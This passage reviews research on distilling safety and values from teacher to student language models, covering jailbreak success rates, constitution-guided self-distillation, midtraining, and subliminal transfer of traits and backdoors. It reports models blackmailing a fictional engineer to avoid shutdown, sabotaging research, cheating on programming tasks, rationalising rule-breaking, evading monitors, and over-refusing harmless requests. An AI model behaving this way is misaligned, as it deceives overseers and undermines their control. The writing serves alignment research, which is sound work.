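A teacher from the same family as the student may help protect the student's abilities. The 7B Qwen student was about equally safe with the 7B Qwen teacher and the 8B Llama teacher, but it scored 65.3% on MMLU with the Qwen teacher and 25.4% with the Llama teacher. The pattern did not extend to safety, since the Llama teacher produced the safest 14B Qwen student, even though one of the other teachers came from the same base model as that student.

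Safety training can weaken a student's other abilities even when the teacher is strong. The three small models that Zhang and colleagues trained on o1-mini's answers all got worse at the maths benchmark GSM8K, and training on plain refusals alone caused a similar loss.

### Traces of the original model

Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that many of the remaining unsafe answers come from the student's original model. They sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that, for many of the prompts a student had first failed, most of the eight answers were safe. They also compared each trained student with its original version. The two models had more similar token probabilities, and more similar internal activations at the end of the answer, when the student's answer was unsafe than when it was safe.

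Picking whichever of the eight answers had activations least like the original model's reduced attack success by 28% to 35% relative to taking a single answer, while picking at random made almost no difference. Selecting by activations also lowered scores on GSM8K by 8% and on MMLU by 11%.

A simpler explanation for the similarity is that all the training prompts were harmful, so the student mostly practised refusing, and almost any answer that complies will look more like the original model. The original model also can't be the only source of unsafe answers, because four of the seven teachers made the Llama student less safe than its original version. Reinforcement learning didn't reliably fix such problems, and with the 8B Llama teacher it raised the Llama student's attack success rate from 12.8% to 32.4%.

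Students may also learn to sound as if they are reasoning about safety without doing much of it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B's decision to refuse depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning, while the decision developed more gradually in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The paper suggests distillation as one cause of this difference, but the two models differ in many other ways. Despite its shallow reasoning, R1-Distill-Llama-8B was the best teacher for three of the six students.

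### Why an earlier study favoured smaller teachers

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, concluded that smaller reasoning models make better safety teachers than larger ones, because a small student can't follow the reasoning of a very capable model. They also found a lower limit on teacher size. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B sometimes gave harmful answers even when given the policy, and its student did badly even after they filtered out those answers. For the teacher, they chose the 14B model from the same series.

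Their comparison of teachers used one student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 10,000 training prompts and 250 test prompts from WildJailbreak. With so few test prompts, an attack success rate of 12% has a standard error of about two points, so small differences between teachers could be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang used a larger training set, six students and all 2,000 WildJailbreak test prompts.

The two studies partly agree on the student and test that both used. In the later study, that student's attack success rate was 21.9% with the 7B Qwen teacher, 20.8% with the 14B and 24.0% with the 32B, but only 18.8% with the 70B Llama teacher. Still, across all six students, attack success tended to rise with the size of the R1 teacher. The later study therefore shows that the rule has large exceptions, but smaller teachers may still have a weak tendency to produce safer students.

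Absolute scores from the two studies aren't comparable. Before any safety training, the same 1.5B student had an attack success rate of 8.4% on the DAN jailbreaks in one study and 41.9% in the other, although both used Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. Both studies also used Llama-Guard-3-8B to filter the training data, so a student could improve its score by learning to write answers that this particular judge accepts.

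### Safety data that the student writes itself

*ThinkSafe* uses no separate teacher. A frozen copy of the student writes the training answers. For harmful requests, the copy gets an added instruction saying that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. It answers harmless requests without this instruction. Llama Guard then removes any unsafe answers.

The argument for doing this is that the student's own safe answers require the smallest change. Let *p* be the student's probabilities over whole answers, α the share of its answers that the filter accepts, and *p*<sup>+</sup> the distribution of those accepted answers. For any other distribution *r* of acceptable answers,

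$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p)=-\ln\alpha+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

Suppose a student gives one safe answer 20% of the time, another 10% of the time, and an unsafe answer otherwise. Training it on its own safe answers, in their natural 2:1 ratio, requires a KL divergence of −ln 0.3 = 1.20 from its original distribution. Training it on a teacher that gives the first safe answer 10% of the time and the second 90% adds 0.70. The divergence doesn't depend directly on the teacher's size, so a teacher the same size as the student can be as far from it as a larger one. Instructing the student to refuse also shifts its answers, so training on its own answers keeps the advantage only if this shift is small enough.

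The table shows results for a 1.7B Qwen student. The figure for harmful answers is an average over three tests, and the reasoning score is an average over four mathematics and science tests.

| Training data | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| Refusals without reasoning | 26.7% | 61.6% | 64.0% |
| SafeChain (from a larger model) | 49.6% | 1.6% | 60.9% |
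| STAR-1 (from a larger model) | 30.6% | 10.8% | 65.0% |
| The student's own answers | 22.5% | 2.0% | 64.4% |

SafeChain is the fairest comparison because it uses the same prompts, whereas STAR-1 has only about 1,000 examples. But some of the benefit came from the instruction to refuse, not from which model wrote the answers. When the student wrote its own answers without that instruction, the results were worse.

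*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Its student, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, resisted attacks much better when it learned from DeepSeek-V3.2 or a 235B Qwen model than when it learned from itself. Shi and colleagues found this same model too weak to teach safety reasoning. The training material also included analyses of how attacks work, which a small model may not be able to write. Self-written data may be enough to bring out what a student already knows about harm, but the student may need a stronger teacher to learn something new.

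### Refusing too much

A student that gives fewer harmful answers may also refuse most harmless requests. In the smallest *ThinkSafe* experiment, a 0.6B student's rate of harmful answers was 30.7% after training on refusals without reasoning and 37.4% after training on its own data. But the refusal-trained student also refused 83.6% of harmless requests, compared with 6.4% for the student trained on its own data. Pathmanathan and Huang tested general ability with mathematics and knowledge questions, which would not show whether a student refuses harmless questions about weapons or drugs.

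A teacher that refuses too much doesn't always produce students that do the same. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but its students, trained with a localized form of on-policy distillation, did not refuse too often. The study identified the students' refusals by searching for set phrases, so it may have missed refusals worded differently.

A mathematical model in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) predicts that a student will become better at telling harmful from harmless requests if the teacher treats them very differently, and that the teacher's accuracy at other tasks matters less. *SafeSteer*'s teacher treated nearly all requests the same way, so its students must have learned this distinction elsewhere, such as from their earlier training or the choice of training prompts.

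### Safety lost during ordinary distillation

Students can become less safe even when their training isn't meant to teach them about safety. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* distilled Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models into smaller ones from the same families, using 15,000 harmless instructions. It compared training text with and without a *chat template*, the markers that show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin.

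The table shows attack success rates on two tests. The "no teacher" students trained on the dataset's own answers instead.

| Student and test | Before training | No teacher, with template | Distilled, with template | Distilled, without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
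| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

The teacher added to the harm in some cases, most clearly for Llama on HarmBench. But Qwen lost about as much safety without a teacher, as did Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Much of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning on harmless instructions, and a safer teacher would not necessarily have prevented it.

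Leaving out the template reduced the damage in every row. The students also became less helpful than those trained with the template, though more helpful than before training. The researchers conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's. However, safety barely changed when only one of the two models used the template, whichever model it was, and fell most when both used it. Students with mismatched templates may have learned less from their teachers.

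### One teacher with two dispositions

The clearest evidence that a teacher's own behaviour matters comes from *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026), which changed little else. Like Mistral's comparison of preference-tuned teachers, it used versions of the same model as teachers. Tang and Yen trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people and another to avoid them, using the same 22 scenarios. Both versions and the original model then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three had answered correctly, and trained students on those answers. Each student had a different base model from its teacher.

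The students took ManagerBench, a test in which an AI agent must choose between pursuing its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

| Version of the teacher | Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Original | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |

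The students followed their teachers' dispositions even though the training answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. Students of harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers were almost equally accurate on new science questions, so a capability test would not have revealed the problem. A third student showed the same pattern, but the effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher and nearly disappeared in one student.

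Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher made safer choices, but they also became less willing to pursue their goal when only property was at risk. The safer behaviour did not extend consistently to refusing harmful requests, which is unsurprising because the teachers didn't differ significantly on tests of refusal.

On-policy distillation had a similar effect, although the students wrote all the text and the teachers only scored it. The Granite student avoided harm in 33.4% of cases with the harm-accepting teacher and in 42.5% with the harm-avoiding one.

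Later safety training reduced the damage but did not remove the difference between students of the harm-accepting teachers and students of the original ones. Tang and Yen used DPO to steer both groups towards safer replies. Among the Granite students, those with harm-accepting teachers then avoided harm in 65.5% of cases, compared with 72.5% for those with original teachers. For the Qwen students, the figures were 39.3% and 52.1%.

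## Does it help if the teacher works from principles and gives reasons?

Tang and Yen trained teachers to have better or worse dispositions. A developer can also change a teacher's behaviour without training, by putting a constitution in its prompt. The main experiments below measured behaviour such as refusals, blackmail and attitudes to risk, and some also measured how much capability the student lost.

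### A model that teaches itself

In *self-distillation*, the teacher and the student are copies of the same model, but only the teacher's prompt contains extra information. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), this information is the solution to a problem. For teaching aligned behaviour, it is a constitution or a safety policy. Training reduces the difference between the two copies until the student behaves much like the teacher without seeing the document.

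Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, used on-policy distillation for this. If *x* is a request, *C* the policy and *y* the student's answer, the student minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,C,y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

where *p* is the student's distribution and *q* the teacher's. Suppose the student starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 30% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities are 10% and 90%. The reverse KL at that token is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) = 1.03, so training pushes the student towards "Sorry". If a request for a recipe gets the same probabilities with or without the policy, the loss is zero and the student doesn't change. The teacher therefore differs from the student mainly where the policy matters.

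Wu and colleagues had a stronger model write harmful requests, then kept those where the policy changed the answer most. To measure the change, they had the student and the teacher, which are copies of the same model, answer each request, and compared how likely the two answers were under the student. A request's score is the average log-probability per token of the student's answer minus that of the teacher's. If these averages are −0.3 and −1.5, the request scores 1.2 and is worth training on. If they are −0.3 and −0.4, it scores only 0.1.

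The table shows results for a 7B Qwen student. The attack figure averages four tests, and the harmless requests are ones that sound dangerous.

| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0 |
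| Self-distillation | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6 |

The student ended up safer without the policy than the original model was with it. One possible reason is that the teacher also changed during training, since its parameters were a moving average of the student's. Song and Zheng cite conflicting results on whether a changing teacher works better than a frozen one. Using a changing teacher may also be risky, since *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that a model can gradually become misaligned by repeatedly teaching itself, even with benign material.

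Self-distillation's advantage over training on the stronger model's answers could come from the training method as well as the teacher. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) found that, with the same self-teacher, off-policy training was faster than on-policy training but levelled off at a lower score on a capability task based on Wikipedia.

The choice of requests mattered too. On WildJailbreak, 12.4% of attacks succeeded after self-distillation on the selected requests, compared with about 26% when Wu and colleagues picked requests at random. Fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers gave 13.7%.

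A teacher can share all the student's original parameters and still have little effect. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make models cautious about gambling with resources, because people might be able to pay a cautious but misaligned AI to cooperate. Their constitution set the intended degree of caution with a formula for the value of *x* dollars, *u*(*x*) = −*e*<sup>−0.01*x*</sup>. Under this formula, a coin flip for $100 is worth

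$$-100\ln\left(0.5e^{-1}+0.5\right)\approx \$38$$

so the model should take a sure $39 over the coin flip, but not a sure $37.

Two Gemma and two Qwen models behaved cautiously with the constitution in their prompts. After distillation, the Gemma students nearly matched their teachers, but the Qwen students improved much less. The Gemma students barely changed over the first few million tokens of training, so a developer who stopped early would have thought the method had failed. All four models developed a stronger preference for short-term rewards, which nobody had intended.

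### "Teaching Claude Why"

The most detailed study of reasons in alignment training is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers looked for training data that would stop this, working mostly with Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. At the start, the rate averaged 22% across the three tests.

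They first used Claude to write and answer scenarios similar to the tests. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had behaved well, according to a model judge. Training on these reduced the rate only to 15%.

Next, the researchers added instructions to Claude's system prompt while it answered, then removed them before training. In the best version, they told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. Claude's answers then included more ethical reasoning, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant refused to misbehave in both sets of transcripts. Results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

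In their best dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains the trade-offs and suggests who should decide. Kutasov and colleagues produced the dataset in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
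2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and improve the message.
5. Have Claude answer, with added instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit the constitution better.

| Training data | Misaligned choices |
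|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, filtered for good conduct (30M tokens) | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning (29M tokens) | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up (85M tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3M tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without step 4 | 2% |
| Advice, without step 6 | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best result on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. This is good evidence of generalisation, because the student was trained to give advice in conversation but was tested as an agent.

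In this dataset, Claude was a good teacher only when it also checked its answers against the principles and revised them (step 6). Without that step, training on its answers barely helped, even though it had been instructed to follow the constitution.

### Choosing who writes the answers

Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 rather than the more capable Claude Opus 4 to write the advice because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove. This was a sensible precaution because Tang and Yen found that students pick up their teachers' dispositions. But Kutasov and colleagues report no comparison with answers written by Opus 4, so we don't know whether it would have taught worse. Sonnet 4 was also the student, so its answers may have worked partly because they were close to what the student would write.

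Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used to score answers in reinforcement learning. This worked even less well than filtering for good conduct. They think the preference model, like Claude, was "not well calibrated" on appropriate behaviour in such situations. They seem to mean that it misjudged which answers were good. They report no calibration error, so the result is weak evidence on whether a teacher with accurate probabilities teaches better.

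In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) had a separate model, GLM 4.5 Air, write answers guided by a constitution of about ten statements, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". They used DPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma students to prefer these answers to their own. Each student then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on both.

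To measure character, the researchers told each student to adopt one of two traits without naming it, and a judge identified which one the student had chosen. Training with one outside teacher made the three students much more alike, raising the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits from 0.44 to 0.87. The judge was the same model as the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, and may be especially good at recognising traits expressed in its own style. The method also worked with a constitution for a malicious assistant, so a written constitution helps only if its content is good.

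A separate teacher model can instil a trait more strongly than the student can by teaching itself, but it can also do more damage to the student's capability. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, started with answers by GPT-4.1 that showed concern for animals. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, a 4B Qwen model, then rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites produced a stronger trait than training on the student's own, but it also reduced the student's accuracy more on GPQA, a difficult science test. The same happened when the trait was a desire to avoid being shut down.

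The damage seems to depend on how the teacher writes. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the student's GPQA accuracy, but rewrites by a 27B Qwen model preserved it about as well as the student's own rewrites did. In a separate experiment with a 32B student, de la Fuente and Conmy mixed Claude's alignment data with the student's own answers to unrelated questions. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the intended behaviour.

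### Teaching the principles first

A student can also read about the principles before it sees any examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on documents discussing its constitution. One copy of a Llama model read documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses by their affordability, and another copy read documents that explained it by loyalty to America. Both copies then trained on identical examples of the cheese preference. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second favoured more pro-American political positions.

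In the blackmail-style tests, the documents and fine-tuning together reduced misaligned choices from 68% to 5% for one 32B Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for another. Fine-tuning alone on answers with written reasoning, as in deliberative alignment, reduced them to 48% and 14%. But with enough examples, fine-tuning with reasoning matched the combination on the second model, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

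Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think this training helps because a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that small changes to later training examples could undo this kind of training. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a fair-allocation charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190M tokens about the charter, mixed with an equal amount of general text, and then on 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same answer. When the rules disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the training examples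 (2%) favoured the cheapest crew instead, the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally when asked about it in conversation, so a developer who only asked a student about its principles would have missed the failure. The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the examples never demonstrated. The model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that was not given documents about them.

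### When later training rewards misbehaviour

A taught character also has to survive later training. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained two of Li and colleagues' models on harmless, unrelated answers. The model that had only been fine-tuned lost up to 88% of its improvement in behaviour, while the one trained on the documents before fine-tuning lost up to 39%. This result comes from a single run. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not push the student to abandon its principles.

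Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the opposite case. They taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a constitution of five rules, including to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. They trained the model on documents, then on its own answers written with the constitution in its prompt, and finally with rewards from a judge that checked its answers against the constitution. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the rules.

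In one experiment, models earned rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for the models taught a constitution. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%. A model taught a constitution without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

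The constitution also affected how the models reasoned. When models that had been taught a constitution gave harmful answers, 92% of the time they first argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers. A monitor that reads the reasoning could look for such arguments.

In another experiment, models learned to cheat on programming tasks whether or not they had been taught the constitution. Monitors caught fewer of the taught models' cheats on one of two tests. But the taught models kept some of their character outside the rewarded behaviour. They cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks that were easy to game. Khursheed and colleagues deliberately made it possible to cheat on every programming task, so ordinary training would probably erode a character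 more slowly.

### Are the reasons responsible?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a student should learn why an action is right as well as what to do. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the answers with reasons were better in other ways. Instructions to think carefully about ethics may also make an answer more thorough and honest, and a rewrite can correct bad advice while adding reasons to good advice. The drop from 19% to about 1% therefore combines the effects of the reasons and of better answers. The researchers also list data quality among their main lessons.

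De la Fuente and Conmy tested a much simpler behaviour, putting the final answer in a box. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems and checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions.

| Training examples | Other answers boxed |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| Boxed answers after "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| Boxed answers after a sentence unrelated to boxes | 62.5% |

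The unrelated sentence was "This is one question from a larger set of problems." It produced 62% of the gain that the stated rule did, and the researchers can't explain why. Other filler sentences worked less well. Some of the apparent effect of giving a reason may therefore come from any change to the form of the examples. The "reason" here is also just the rule itself, without an explanation of why anyone should follow it.

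In a more closely matched control for concern about animals, the teacher kept its practical advice but replaced the reasons about animal welfare with ordinary practical ones. Students trained on these answers showed less concern than those trained on answers with the original reasons. But the judge scored how much concern an answer expressed, so a student could score higher by repeating the welfare reasons even if its advice was the same.

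Li and colleagues expanded a set of five rules into two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added more specific rules. Both versions reduced misaligned choices, but explanations worked better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its rules to justify harm. In one model, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. In the other, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with extra rules.

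Khursheed and colleagues found no such advantage. They gave the same rules with no reason, with the reason that the constitution assigns them, or with a reason based on American interests. The models trained on the three versions gave way to the opposing rewards to a similar extent and argued their way around the rules about equally often, though there was only one model per version. The experiment also doesn't test whether a moral reason would hold up better, because the third version's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

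Reasons probably help a student apply a rule in new situations, but no experiment has measured how much of the improvement in *Teaching Claude Why* came from the reasons. To find out, a developer could have one teacher write two sets of answers with the same advice, length and care, giving the constitution's reasons in one set and irrelevant reasons in the other, and then train a student on each. The test should score what the students do as agents and ignore how they explain it.

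## What does a teacher pass on without showing it?

Before training a student on a teacher's answers, developers usually remove the bad ones. This isn't always enough, because students can pick up a teacher's traits from data with no visible sign of them. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*. Many of the experiments below measured harmless traits, such as a favourite animal. Others measured aligned behaviour by counting harmful advice or answers to dangerous requests.

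### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to make a model love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded replies that broke a strict format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the prompt. This student preferred owls much more often than the original model did, and more often than a control student trained on numbers the original model wrote without the prompt.

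Misalignment spread in the same way. A misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with acceptable reasoning. A student trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Neither people reading the data nor language models asked to look for the traits could reliably find them. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

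The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. With full fine-tuning, which updates all the student's parameters, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, it did so 87% of the time when the add-on was the smallest they tried. More training examples also strengthened the effect, and full fine-tuning needed far more of them than a small add-on did.

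A developer can also miss the effect by testing with a different system prompt from the one used in training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the preference weakened or disappeared when the prompts differed.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain these results. It concerns a teacher and student that start with identical parameters:

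1. A little training gives the teacher a trait by changing its parameters.
2. Because the same parameters produce all of the teacher's outputs, its outputs on unrelated prompts change slightly too.
3. The student trains to match those unrelated outputs. Since it started from the same parameters, the changes that help it do so point partly in the direction the teacher moved.
4. Moving in that direction also gives the student some of the trait.

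Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. Its liking for owls is *a*, and its answer to a question about numbers is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* to 0.1, which also changes its number answer to 0.1. A student that starts from the same model and trains only on the teacher's number answer raises both parameters equally, to 0.05. It now gives the same number answer as the teacher and has half the teacher's liking for owls. If the student were an unrelated model, its number answer might be *b* − *a*. Matching the teacher's answer would then lower *a* to −0.05, so the student would like owls less.

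In general, let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters and *J* a table of how strongly each parameter affects each output on the training data. If the student minimises squared error, its first small step is proportional to *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\Delta\cdot\left(J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta\right)=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training data. The overlap is zero if the teacher's new trait leaves its outputs on those data unchanged.

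The theorem requires a shared starting point and covers only one small training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the mechanism lasts through a full training run. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten outputs, one per digit, and had three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same parameters and trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

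The student never saw a digit, but it recognised 55% of them on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing. This goes further than the experiment by Hinton and colleagues, whose student had seen the other nine digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. That part was tiny, because the updates were on average almost at right angles to the direction that improves digit recognition, but it added up over many steps.

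The theorem doesn't guarantee much transfer. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teachers to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, then showed students only the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. With two ordinary image classifiers, almost none of the confusion transferred. With a small, simpler network, the student made the error 41% as often as its teacher. In their version of the spare-output experiment, transfer weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point.

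### A direction inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, proposed a more specific explanation for language models. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. To find the vector for a prompt such as "You love cats", they compared the teacher's average activations with and without the prompt. As the student trained on numbers the teacher had generated, its activations shifted in a similar direction to the vector.

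To test whether this shift caused the preference, the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, but left the prompt in place. This prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference.

The explanation also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, how well a vector steered the original model correlated with how strongly a student acquired the preference (rank correlation 0.75). Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students did not learn to prefer them.

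It also suggests why numbers from one model seldom influence another. A vector for cats makes a model mention cats, which a filter can catch, but it also has arbitrary side effects, such as making some numbers slightly more likely. These side effects depend on the model. After filtering, only they remain, and another model may not associate those numbers with cats. Blank and colleagues found that adding a trait's vector to OLMo made the model worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

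A single vector explains only part of what a student picks up from its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students moved in roughly their teacher's direction but only 26% of the way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also acquire capabilities and *backdoors* (behaviours that appear only after a trigger). It adds that a steering vector may not reproduce all of these.

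### Transfer between different models

In the original experiments, Qwen2.5 did not pick up GPT-4.1 nano's preferences when trained on numbers that GPT-4.1 nano had generated. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model. The *Nature* version of their paper broadened this requirement to include "behaviourally matched" base models.

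In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a very small model with versions that differ in their starting parameters or in the order of their training text. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal. The last column gives the median rise in that probability among those runs, compared with a matching control.

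| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and text order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

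In every row, transfer between different models was more common than chance would explain, but it was usually small. The strongest cases in Pythia often followed long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. Subliminal learning can therefore occur without a shared base model, but sharing one makes a large difference when the student sees only numbers.

Sharing a base model made no consistent difference in on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of them the teacher had more influence than one made from the student's own base model. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher still gave the word "bear" a higher probability than usual. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from the 160M model to the 410M one. Much of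 the trait was therefore visible in the teacher's probabilities, which a text-only filter would not check.

Ordinary writing can also pass traits between model families. Feng and colleagues describe *phantom transfer*, in which a teacher model with a preference, such as a love of the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions, and unrelated models trained on those answers pick up the preference even after strict filtering. But later work found faint traces of the preference in the answers, and people and model judges could often identify them. Similar traces might explain why Tang and Yen's student models picked up an attitude to risk from ordinary science answers, although their base models differed from the teacher's.

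### Misalignment in text the student wrote

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that on-policy distillation was less safe than fine-tuning, even though the on-policy student never trains on text the teacher wrote. They made misaligned teachers by fine-tuning chat models on harmful answers of one kind, such as bad medical advice. Each student started as the original, well-behaved version of its teacher and then trained on 240 ordinary requests. Some students were fine-tuned on the teacher's answers after a judge removed the bad ones, some learned from the teacher's full probabilities for those same answers (off-policy distillation), and the rest used on-policy distillation.

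Askin and colleagues then measured how often each model gave coherent but harmful answers. They averaged the results over 12 teachers per model and 12 kinds of request.

| Model | Teacher | Fine-tuned student | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

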